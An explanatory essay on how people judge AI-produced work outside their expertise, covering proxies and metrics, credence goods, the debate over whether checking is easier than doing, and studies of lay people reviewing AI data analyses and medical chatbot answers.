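# Judging AI-assisted work one could not do oneself: quality metrics, proxies and their limits

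## What does it mean to judge work that one could not do?

People now use AI systems, chiefly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, to produce translations, computer programs, contracts and data analyses that they lack the training to produce themselves. They may have no direct way to tell whether the work is any good. Anyone who has paid a mechanic has faced the same problem, and economists have written about it since the 1970s.

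Suppose a manager at a small firm that sells commercial ovens has to send a Korean buyer the terms of a warranty, but she reads no Korean. She pastes the English text into a chatbot, gets back a page of Korean and has to decide whether to send it. She wants the buyer to understand who owes what to whom in the same way she does. That shared understanding is the **target quality**, the result she wants from the work, and she cannot observe it. She can observe that the page has as many paragraphs as the original, that the number 24 still appears where the warranty period should be, and that the chatbot's reply includes no caveats. Each of these is a **proxy**, something easier to observe than the target quality, which she uses in its place. If the software also gives a quality score of 94 out of 100, that score is a **metric**, a proxy expressed as a number.

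**Validity** is the degree to which a metric reflects the target quality in the setting where someone uses it. The metric behind the score of 94 might agree closely with professional translators on news articles but hardly at all on warranty terms, where one wrong verb can turn "may repair" into "must replace". The manager needs to know whether the score is valid for legal Korean, and she is badly placed to find out.

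She is a **non-specialist** here, meaning a person who could not do the task to a professional standard without AI, whatever her skill at other work. She can still do some **verification**, which means checking an output against a definite standard, such as a test, a source or a proof checker. For example, she can verify that the 24 survived. **Evaluation** is the wider task of judging how good the output is, including what is missing from it. If the chatbot dropped a clause from the middle of a long paragraph, she could not tell from the page that it was missing.

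Real workers describe something close to her position. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 people in 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. They usually found drafting easier than making an AI draft defensible enough to send to a client. The researchers call this second task "release work". It involved checking the draft against the standards of the trade, looking for real sources when the AI's references failed, and deciding which jobs to keep away from the AI. The interviews took place between July and October 2023, and the models have improved a great deal since. Better drafts may need fewer repairs, but someone still has to decide whether a draft is fit to send.

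### Four abilities

"Being able to judge" a piece of work can mean having any of several abilities, and a person may have one without the others.

Doing the task is the plainest. The manager cannot write Korean, so she lacks it.

Spotting an error is a different ability, and she has a little of it. She would notice if the 24 had become a 42. Measuring this ability takes two numbers, the share of real errors a person catches and the share of sound passages she wrongly flags, because a reader who marked every sentence as doubtful would catch every error but help no one.

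Ranking two versions is a different task. Given translations from two chatbots, the manager might prefer the one without a visible slip in the date, and be wrong because that version reverses an obligation in a sentence she cannot read. Even a correct ranking leaves open whether the better version is good enough to send. Ranking is still a common way to score AI systems, partly because the judge doesn't have to define "good". Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that graders for GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark built from professional tasks, compared the work of models and humans without knowing which was which, and rated one as better than, as good as or worse than the other. Those graders were experts in the work, but a non-specialist can fill in the same form and it will look just as complete.

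People judging such work also need to know how far to trust their own verdict. **Calibration** is the match between how confident people are in an output and how often it is right. It matters because people decide whether to seek help based on how confident they are. Suppose a professional translator would charge the manager $80 to check the page and would catch any serious mistake, which would otherwise cost the firm $2,000. The check is worth the fee whenever the chance of a serious mistake exceeds 80/2,000, or 4%. A manager who feels 98% sure estimates her expected loss at $40 and sends the page unchecked. If the pages she feels that sure about are right only 80% of the time, her expected loss is actually $400, and with better calibration she would have paid for the check even though her Korean was no better.

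Most studies of AI at work do not separate these abilities, because they score what a person and an AI system produce together. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, partly separated them. They observed 20 professionals (designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists) working on a data-science assignment for 30 minutes with an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own. The participants then did two exercises on a related analysis without the agent. They improved a flawed plan in one and critiqued a finished notebook of code and results in the other. Everyone started from the same plan and notebook, so a good critique could not have come from the agent.

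On the fourth ability, Ma and colleagues found that participants who trusted the agent more also felt more confident, but independent ratings of their work were no higher. The study had only 20 participants, and the researchers themselves describe its findings as hypothesis-generating.

### Credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows; clothes as a search good, which the buyer inspects before paying; and wine as an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced a further category, **credence goods**, whose quality the buyer cannot readily judge even after use. Car repair is the standard example, because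 the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

The survey by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguishes three ways such a buyer can lose. In undertreatment, she needs a big repair but gets a small one; in overtreatment, she needs a small repair but gets a big one; and in overcharging, she gets the small repair she needs but pays for a big one. Which she should fear depends on what she can check. If she pays only when the car runs afterwards, she rules out undertreatment, but when a small repair is enough, a dishonest mechanic will do it and bill for a big one. If she also asks him to leave the old part in the boot as proof that he replaced it, he cannot bill for work he did not do, but he can still replace sound parts if big repairs earn him more. She can detect this only if she can inspect the old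 part and recognise that it was sound.

There is some evidence that the buyer's own knowledge makes a difference. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors and their families may also differ from other people in health and habits, so unnecessary surgery may not explain the whole gap. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction if surgeons recommend fewer operations to patients who can question them.

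Most buyers cannot acquire the expert's knowledge, so societies have developed ways to manage without it. In licensing, a board of qualified examiners tests a doctor once, and thousands of patients rely on the result. The licence certifies only the doctor, though, and any single diagnosis may still be wrong. Reputation brings good sellers returning customers, but it works only if customers eventually find out what they got, and with a credence good many never do. A second opinion, in which another expert checks the first, is probably the closest thing to direct evaluation that a layperson can buy. The customer has to pay for a second diagnosis, however, and some of the models in the survey predict markets in which customers spend too much on going from expert to expert. Other arrangements change the seller's incentives. A warranty makes a botched repair expensive for the garage, and separating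 doctors from pharmacies means that the prescriber earns nothing from the sale of the drug.

### When the buyer is also the producer

Ten years ago the oven manager would have bought her Korean text from a translation agency. She could not have judged it then either, but a translator who knew Korean would have read it before delivery, and a bad translation could have hurt the agency's reputation. With the chatbot she produces the text herself, in that she gives the instructions, accepts the result and sends it under the firm's name, but she must still take it on trust, as a buyer would. The Korean customer may reasonably assume that somebody at the firm can vouch for it.

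The economic theory of credence goods fits this situation only in part. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) describe credence markets as places where informed expert sellers meet uninformed consumers, and the concern in that literature is mostly fraud, where the expert knows the truth and profits by hiding it. The manager may be dealing with no informed party at all. The risk to her is incompetence, such as a fluent page that is wrong though nobody meant to deceive her. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention sellers of differing ability in a footnote but set them aside because the problem, though real, is less specific to credence goods. For AI-assisted work, incompetence is close to being the main problem, and remedies aimed at the seller's motives do little to address it.

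One estimate of how common her position is comes from Ma and colleagues, who say that in 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use, people do work that belongs to another occupation. They cite OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), a web announcement of 27 July. *Work at the Frontier* (2026), the study behind the announcement, by the OpenAI researchers Chin and Richmond, measured something narrower than "use".

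Chin and Richmond took a random sample of over 800,000 work-related messages from American users in eight occupation groups, including engineering, legal, marketing and sales. The researchers did not read the messages. ChatGPT matched each one to an activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what occupations involve. Activities common to most of the groups, such as writing emails, counted as generic and made up 61.5% of messages. Another 21.8% fell within the user's own occupation, and the remaining 16.8% belonged to a different one. Among non-generic messages, the share belonging to a different occupation was 43.5% overall, 77% for customer-experience staff and 75% for designers.

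The 16.8% is a share of messages, not of workers or working hours. It also doesn't count non-specialists. It includes a salesperson who is good with spreadsheets and asks for help with a financial calculation, but excludes a poor writer who has ChatGPT edit a proposal, because editing counts as generic. Chin and Richmond say they did not observe how good the output was, whether anyone used it, whether a specialist reviewed it, or whether the user could have managed without AI. The figure may also be too low. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared their own national survey with measures drawn from chat logs and found that measures based on the logs tend to class too many conversations as generic. If that holds for OpenAI's sample, some of the 61.5% classed as generic is cross-occupation work.

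Among users with a typical volume of messages, the cross-occupation share was 18.9% in workspaces of two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than a hundred. The gap is small, and among heavy users the share did not fall steadily as workspace size increased. But the gap fits Chin and Richmond's suggestion that people turn to AI when there is no specialist nearby. If they are right, cross-occupation work is somewhat more common where a second opinion is hardest to get.

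OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (September 2026) reports that tasks outside their occupation can become a regular part of how people use AI. According to a Chinese press account, 财联社's *OpenAI最新研究* (2026), workers who had used AI for a particular task outside their occupation in one month had a 23.6% chance of using it for that task the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who had not. Their requests outside their own field were slightly shorter than those within it and somewhat more likely to ask the AI to check or verify something. In the report's phrase, people "borrow expertise" by describing the situation and asking for the finished work, whereas someone who wanted to learn the skill would ask how to do it. People who do this repeatedly may get no better at judging the results.

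### Output, outcome and activity

A message to ChatGPT is evidence of **activity**, the effort and resources that go into work. Activity can be measured in hours, prompts or tokens (the fragments of words that language models process). **Output** is the thing produced, such as a report or the page of Korean. **Outcome** is what happens because of the output, such as a better decision or a buyer who knows what the warranty covers. People use metrics for all three and do not always notice which one they have measured.

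The names of metrics can be misleading. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that firms in the top 10% of AI usage generate 8.3 times as many "output tokens" per active user as typical firms. Despite its name, this is an activity metric in the sense used here, since it counts the text that the models generated, whether or not anybody needed it. OpenAI reasonably calls it "a proxy for depth of use". It would be a poor proxy for the quality of the work, because a model that succeeds on its fifth attempt generates more tokens than one that succeeds on its first.

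Output metrics, such as the score of 94 or the share of automated tests that a program passes, come nearer to what people want. They still describe the product, though, and a report can be accurate without improving the decision it was meant to inform. Outcome metrics come closest to the target quality, but they arrive late and also reflect other causes. If no oven breaks down in 24 months, the manager will never hear a complaint about the warranty, however bad the Korean was. If a dispute does arise, the translation may have had nothing to do with it.

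The numbers she can get today are mostly the ones furthest from what she cares about. She knows at once how many minutes the chatbot saved her, and the software gives her its score in seconds, but she may find out in two years, if an oven fails, whether the Korean buyer understood the terms. Her employer has the same numbers and may start to reward staff for them. That would raise a further worry, Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it.

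## Is checking work easier than doing it?

If checking were always much easier than doing, the oven manager could leave the Korean to the chatbot and spend a few minutes making sure it was right. Many computer scientists and AI researchers think checking usually is easier, and for some problems they are plainly correct.

Few people can work out in their heads which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051. Someone who tries dividing by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) will fail 22 times before reaching 83. But anyone given the answer 83 × 97 can check it in a line, no matter who found the factors or how. Since 97 is 3 less than 100, they can take 83 × 100, which is 8,300, and subtract 83 × 3, which is 249, to get 8,051.

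### The case for yes

Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the problem's size (say, as its square or cube). A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one. For example, a driver who must visit 40 shops in under 300 km may have to try a vast number of orders to find a route, but can check a proposed route by ticking off the shops and adding up the distances. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. If they are right, checking is sometimes easier than solving, however clever the solver is.

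In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) argues that if checking is far easier than solving, an unreliable AI system may still be useful, because the user can throw the wrong answers away. One of his examples is differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rate of change and can take inspired guesswork to solve. Suppose a chatbot claims that y = e²ˣ solves the equation y′ = 2y. The rate of change of e²ˣ is 2e²ˣ, which is 2y, so the claim is right. The check takes seconds, but only for someone who knows some calculus. It also shows only that e²ˣ is one solution, and would not reveal that the chatbot had left out others, such as 5e²ˣ.

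AI researchers care about the gap between doing work and checking it partly because of how they train models. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) compares how long various tasks take to do and to check. A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some tasks take longer to check than to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years, and fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it.

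Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. A competition maths problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and a program is quick to check once someone has written thorough tests. This should help non-specialists, since a specialist can prepare a check once for thousands of people to reuse, though they all depend on the specialist having prepared it well.

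Wei also proposes "verifier's law", that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The ideal task has a right answer that everyone agrees on and a check that takes seconds, runs on many solutions at once and tracks their quality closely. It also helps if solutions can be ranked from worse to better. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem of this kind within a few years. If he is right, AI will improve fastest where errors are easy to catch. A growing share of the remaining errors will then be in work that is hard to check, which is awkward for people like the oven manager.

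Jan Leike, who worked at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), argues more broadly in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many domains. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and employers assess their staff in a fraction of the time the work takes.

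Leike's most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that a typical paper takes over 1,000 hours to produce and about 12 to review, yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. The reviewers did better, but they were specialists who write such papers themselves, so the example mostly shows that evaluating work takes less effort than doing it for people who can do both.

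Leike names several exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether someone else's is genuine. Buyers of food supplements would need laboratory equipment to know what they are getting, and the market is full of poor products, much as the theory of credence goods would predict. He also leaves open whether reviewing code without running it is easier than writing it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he limited the principle to "a lot of tasks that we care about".

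Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, defends a similar view of research and development in almost every field. He thinks, for example, that checking whether a computer chip is good is much easier than building one, especially if you can run experiments on it.

### The case for no

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, thinks P and NP have given people the wrong intuition. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (Wentworth, 2022) points out that NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so examples from NP show only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that eventually stops running. Anyone who can program can write one, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

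Christiano replied under the post that people who delegate work seldom face such cases. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and the one you get is barely over six inches, you can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, a customer who gets a program too tangled to check can send it back. Wentworth answered that this doesn't help against a supplier who is trying to fool you, because he will look for work that seems clear but isn't. He also said that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If the penalty for missing a mistake were death, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano said that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a fault.

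Christiano's answer works well for a firm that orders hundreds of similar jobs, since it can drop a supplier whose work keeps failing. It helps less when a manager has only one warranty to send. She also can't send back the sentences that are too tangled to check, because she can't read Korean and so can't tell which ones they are.

Another reader of Wentworth's post suggested an example that applies to 8,051. To make a number that is the product of two primes, you pick two primes and multiply them. To confirm that someone else's number is such a product, without knowing the primes, you have to factor it. The difficulty of the check depends on what comes with the answer, so it makes sense for a customer to ask for the factors too. But some answers have no short proof. The driver can show that a route under 300 km exists by producing it, but showing that none exists may mean ruling out an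 enormous number of routes. AI-written reports contain many claims that something does not exist, such as "no other clause limits the warranty".

Wentworth's main objection, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), is practical and has less to do with computer science. He expects that if he researched something in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He would have missed them because he didn't know what to look for, and the manufacturers had no reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He gives no count of good and bad products to support this. One commenter reported the opposite experience, and mostly found clever design choices when he or she learned more about popular products. In both accounts, the buyer had missed much of what made the product good or bad.

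Wentworth's earlier essay *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) applies the argument to people who can afford any expert. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year an English farmer protected his family by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have offered a fortune for such a treatment, but he could not have told the farmer from the quacks who would also have responded. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (Wentworth, 2020) makes the same point about American presidents, who cannot distinguish the few people who know how to raise GDP from the millions who think they do. A controlled trial would have helped the king, because it lets a layperson compare results without understanding the medicine, but he would still have needed to know what a fair trial looks like.

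Some of this disagreement comes from confusing "easier than doing it" with "easy". Leike and Christiano mostly defend the claim that checking is easier than doing, while Wentworth's examples mostly show that checking is often hard. Both can be true. Reading legal Korean, for example, is easier than writing it but still too hard for the manager.

### When checking takes the same knowledge as doing

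In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell students on humour, logical reasoning and English grammar, and asked them how they had done compared with their peers. The weakest quarter did far worse than average but rated themselves above average. Kruger and Dunning argued that the same knowledge lets a person write a correct sentence and recognise one, so people who lack it make mistakes and fail to notice them.

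Some weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited the weakest and strongest students back to grade other students' test papers. The weak students graded less accurately. When asked to rate themselves again, they did not lower their ratings, even though they had now seen better papers than their own. The strong students raised theirs, apparently because they had assumed that everyone else found the test easy too. In a separate study, a short course in logic made weak students better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, and they then rated themselves lower.

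Checking work can be easier than doing it when the check relies on an easier skill. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051, even if they couldn't have factored 8,051 themselves. But checking grammar takes the same knowledge as writing grammatically, so a student who doesn't know when to write "whom" has no easier way to check whether someone else has used it correctly.

The findings about self-ratings face a serious statistical criticism. Suppose every student guessed that they had beaten 60% of the others. The weakest quarter beats only about 12.5% of the group on average, so its members would overrate themselves by an average of 47.5 points. The strongest quarter beats about 87.5% and would underrate itself by 27.5 points. A graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though all the students were equally ignorant of their rank. Luck adds to the effect, since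 some students land in the bottom quarter after a bad day and look overconfident when they describe their usual ability.

Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made a similar argument in 2002, combining luck with the common tendency to rate oneself above average. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) compared people's ratings of their own intelligence with their test scores, using methods less open to this problem. They found little sign that low scorers misjudged themselves more than others did, and called the effect mostly a statistical artefact.

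Statistical effects do not seem to explain the whole finding. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic tests with much larger samples and built those effects into their model. The model fitted the results better when it also assumed that weak performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Kruger and Dunning's weak students overrated themselves but did not generally rate themselves above the strong ones, so the popular claim that the least competent people are the most confident goes too far.

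The criticism also mostly doesn't apply to the grading study, because that study compared the students' marks with the correct answers. If some decent students landed in the weak group by luck, they would have narrowed the difference between the groups. One grammar exercise at one university is weak evidence for a general law, and experiments on how many errors people find in AI output address the question more directly.

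### Judging the source instead

If the manager cannot judge the Korean text, she might judge whoever or whatever produced it. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, lists five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to choose reasonably between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, assessments of their expertise by qualified people (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

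Suppose two chatbots translate the same clause differently and the manager asks each to defend its version. She can't follow the points about Korean grammar, but she may notice that one chatbot answers the other's objections while the other repeats itself. Goldman thinks this kind of performance can be indirect evidence of expertise. It is weaker evidence with language models, because they can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection.

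She could ask a third chatbot which version is right. Goldman warns that agreement adds little evidence unless it is at least partly independent. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Chatbots trained on much the same text may likewise share a mistake. Credentials would help if she knew which ones indicated skill in legal Korean. Looking for bias would do little to protect her from incompetence.

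Goldman puts a good deal of weight on track records. A layperson cannot follow an astronomer's calculation that there will be an eclipse on a certain day, but she can go outside that day and look. Anybody can then check a claim that only experts could assess in advance. If enough such predictions come true, the layperson has good reason to trust the astronomer's other claims about eclipses, including those she will never check.

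The standard objection is that using any of this evidence takes expertise. You need to know some law to see which lawyer answered the question, and you need to know which universities are respectable to learn anything from a degree. C. Thi Nguyen (2020) uses the term "cognitive islands" for fields in which only experts can recognise expertise and outsiders have no test they can apply. The objection is strongest against judging arguments and weakest against track records like the eclipse example. The warranty case is closer to a cognitive island, because the manager may never find out which translation was right.

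Sociologists have found that people can learn to judge a practice without learning to do it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish **contributory expertise**, the ability to do the work of a field, from **interactional expertise**, the ability to talk about it as its practitioners do. Collins, a sociologist, spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists. When he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, other physicists in the field could not reliably tell which answers were his, though he could not have done their research. Theatre critics who can't act and wine judges who have never made wine have a related ability, which Collins and Evans call connoisseurship.

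So people can learn to judge work they can't do themselves. But Collins needed years of conversation with people who corrected him. The manager who asks for a finished page of Korean gets none of that, and she could ask for a hundred such pages without learning to judge Korean legal prose.

Collins and Evans also think that people can reliably judge only those with less expertise than themselves. Someone with a year of Korean can spot a beginner's mistakes but may have no idea which of two professional translators is better. Non-specialists may similarly become less able to judge AI's work as it improves. Ehud Reiter's *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* (2023) describes a study in which therapists and lay people rated two early language models' replies to therapy patients. The two groups' ratings correlated at 0.74 for GPT-2 but only at 0.44 for the better model, GPT-3, perhaps because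 its mistakes were subtler.

### When is checking cheap?

The examples on which the optimists rely tend to have four things in common.

Checking work can be easier than doing it when there is an explicit standard that the person checking can apply. Anyone who can multiply can check whether two proposed factors of 8,051 are correct. Calculus gives an equally explicit standard for a problem involving e²ˣ, but only people who know calculus can apply it. Some work has no such standard, which is why *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) leaves poems and paintings out of the problem of verification. Even in software, somebody has to decide what to test, and Alperen Keles, in a blog post on verification, doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system.

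A layperson can miss errors that aren't visible in the output. Wei says that a layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely, because the site looks the same either way.

The answer 83 × 97 completely solves the problem of factoring 8,051, so the reader doesn't have to check whether anything is missing. But a list of the risks in a contract may contain ten real risks and omit one that could ruin the firm, and checking the ten will not reveal the omission. To notice it, the reader needs some idea of what a complete list would contain, which a non-specialist often lacks.

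Checking is easier when feedback comes early enough to act on. A phone buyer finds out within days whether the battery lasts, and can return the phone if it doesn't. But someone who has eaten bison and broccoli for ten years can't undo it if the diet turns out to have been a bad choice.

A proof in Lean comes closer to meeting these conditions than almost anything else AI produces. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if a step is missing or wrong, usually within seconds or minutes. Leike cites an AI that produces formal proofs as an example of a system whose output people can use safely, because a proof checker accepts only proofs that are correct relative to their axioms. This holds even if the AI is incompetent or dishonest, and the person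 running the checker doesn't need to understand the proof.

A user who relies on Lean to check an AI's proof still needs to understand the theorem. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. One way to state it formally is that for every number n there is a prime p, bigger than n, such that p + 2 is also prime. If the AI leaves out "bigger than n", the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every n. Lean will rightly accept the one-line proof, and a user who can't read the formal statement may believe she has proved a famous conjecture. Lean will also accept a proof that relies on an added axiom, so someone has to check the axioms too.

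Reading a theorem is usually far less work than checking a long proof, so Lean still saves a mathematician a lot of effort. The saving may be smaller outside mathematics. Wentworth argues that when he hires a contractor to write code, stating formally what he wants would take as much work as writing the code, and he may not know what he wants well enough to state it.

A business forecast is much harder to check. Suppose a chatbot tells the oven manager that her firm has a 70% chance of selling more than 1,000 ovens next year. The standard is explicit, since the accounts will show how many it sold, but she has to set her budget now. She can check the arithmetic in the forecast. But if the forecast depends on her biggest customer renewing its contract, she can't see that unless the chatbot stated the assumption. She also can't see that the forecast leaves out a rival's upcoming price cut.

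Even with the accounts, the manager can't tell whether the forecast was good. If the firm sells 1,100 ovens, the forecast will look right, as an accurate forecaster's 70% forecasts do 70% of the time. But a forecaster who says 70% when the real chance is 50% will still look right half the time, so one success is only 1.4 times as likely with the good forecaster as with the bad one. Over 20 forecasts, the good one should average 14 successes and the bad one 10, which begins to show a difference between them, but at one forecast a year the manager would have to wait 20 years.

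She can make the chatbot's forecasts easier to check by changing what she asks for. Monthly forecasts would give her a first result in weeks and 20 results in under two years, though these would count for less than 20 independent tests because neighbouring months tend to rise and fall together. She can also ask the chatbot to list its assumptions. She can check some of these without statistical training, for example by calling her biggest customer to ask whether he plans to renew.

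## How many errors do people find in AI output outside their field?

The oven manager can phone her biggest customer about the renewal only if she has noticed that the forecast depends on it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested whether people in her position notice such things by asking marketing and sales professionals to find the flaws in an AI system's data analyses.

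The ten people in Virk and Liu's first survey used marketing data at work at least once a month, but none had worked as a programmer or data scientist. They judged eight analyses of the same 27 weeks of marketing and sales figures for an imaginary TV company. An AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote and ran the code for each analysis, then described its methods and results in plain English. Virk and Liu edited any descriptions that did not match the code. The participants were therefore looking for flaws in the approach rather than programming bugs, which they could not have seen.

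Participants had good reason to look hard for errors, and few people who read a chatbot's answer at work are as suspicious of it. A highlighted note beside each analysis warned them that the AI often makes mistakes, some of which might be hard to notice. They had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before criticising them, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

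Even so, the group did not detect any flaw consistently. Many of the flaws on the final list were each noticed by only one person, and nobody noticed some of those that Virk and Liu call safety-critical, meaning they could lead to a bad decision.

All ten missed one flaw that a marketer could see without technical knowledge. The task was to find the reasonable levels of advertising spending and other sales drivers that would maximise sales, but the AI considered only levels the company had already tried. If the company had never spent more than $50,000 a week on advertising, for example, the AI could not have recommended $60,000, even if sales had risen with every previous increase. The AI's choice is defensible, because a model fitted to 27 weeks of data may be badly wrong outside the range of that data. But a manager who doesn't notice the restriction will mistake the best budget within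 the old limits for the best budget overall.

Of the 79 flaws the participants identified, 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing knowledge, and 40.7% could be found without either (a flaw could count in more than one category). Some of their other criticisms were wrong. One manager wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing its model than for building it, the reverse of normal practice. Virk and Liu do not report a rate for such false alarms. They also did not give the analyses to data scientists, so it is unclear how much better specialists would have done.

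### Mistakes on the page and things left out

In another task, the AI had to work out how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only one price, $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed this mistake, which a reader can catch just by comparing the question with the answer.

Participants did worse when the AI had left something out. In one task, the AI had to add variables that might help predict sales, and no participant named a useful one that it had missed. Advertising in earlier weeks would have been a good choice, because someone who sees an advert for a television may not buy one until later. In another task, the AI tried to explain sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays or the time of year, and most participants didn't notice.

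The second omission is more surprising, because marketers know to plan for holidays such as Christmas. Virk and Liu think that people struggle to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. Someone working hard to follow an account of a statistical method may have little attention left for what the account leaves out.

The contrast between stated and omitted flaws comes from reading the participants' comments. Virk and Liu did not plant the same flaw in both forms, so the omissions may have been harder to spot for other reasons.

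They ran a second survey to find out why people had missed so much. They suspected that the AI's decisions were hard to find in paragraphs of text, and that readers couldn't think of alternatives to them. So 18 new people read new analyses that the researchers had divided into separate steps. For half of the analyses, each person also saw two alternatives to each of the AI's decisions. Nine people judged each version of each task.

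Eight of nine participants noticed that the AI had tested only one price when the steps appeared alone, but only four of nine did when the alternatives appeared as well. If the format made no difference, an improvement at least as large as the one from five of ten to eight of nine would still occur by chance about one time in 11. The analyses had also changed between the surveys, and this was the only flaw for which the steps made a substantial difference.

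The alternatives often did not help people find a flaw, even when they pointed directly at it, and two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical. But on four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws, though not the ones the alternatives were about. Perhaps seeing that the AI could have done something else made people more critical in general. Virk and Liu regard this as early evidence, which seems right with nine people per version.

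### Claims that don't follow from their evidence

Some mistakes are harder to see because each sentence is true. In one of the analyses, the AI compared two models for predicting sales and recommended the one with the lower "mean squared error", about 133,936,095. This figure is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual sales. Its square root, about 11,573, is roughly how far off a typical prediction was. That would be excellent if the company usually sells 1,000,000 of whatever the data counts, but it would make the model nearly useless for planning if the company usually sells 20,000. The AI wrote only that the lower error indicated better accuracy, which doesn't tell a manager whether the model is accurate enough.

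One marketing associate saw no obvious flaw in the method and approved of comparing two models. A chief marketing officer objected that no data or illustration backed up the result and that "we're just supposed to trust the results". Noticing this lack of evidence did not require knowing what a mean squared error is.

People who ask a chatbot for medical advice have to make a similar check, and they may not know which of their symptoms count for or against a diagnosis. In one experiment, 300 people without medical expertise rated answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online healthcare platform. The rest came from a language model, and physicians had sorted these into high and low accuracy. The participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors'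 answers, and were inclined to follow the potentially harmful advice in them. They rated the high-accuracy answers above the doctors', so they may have noticed some of the difference in accuracy, but not enough to make them distrust the low-accuracy answers.

Rating an answer is easier than using one. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being the patient in one of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose between five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Some consulted one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Doctors supplied the correct answers.

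When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. On their own, the chatbots chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases. People who consulted them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

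Much of the loss came before users had an answer to judge. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Across all conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model.

The rest of the loss has more to do with judgement. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The users' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would give about 34% correct, so the users were only slightly better than random at telling good suggestions from bad ones. This measure of their judgement is imperfect, because they could also list conditions the chatbot had never mentioned, but the result is hard to read as a sign of skill.

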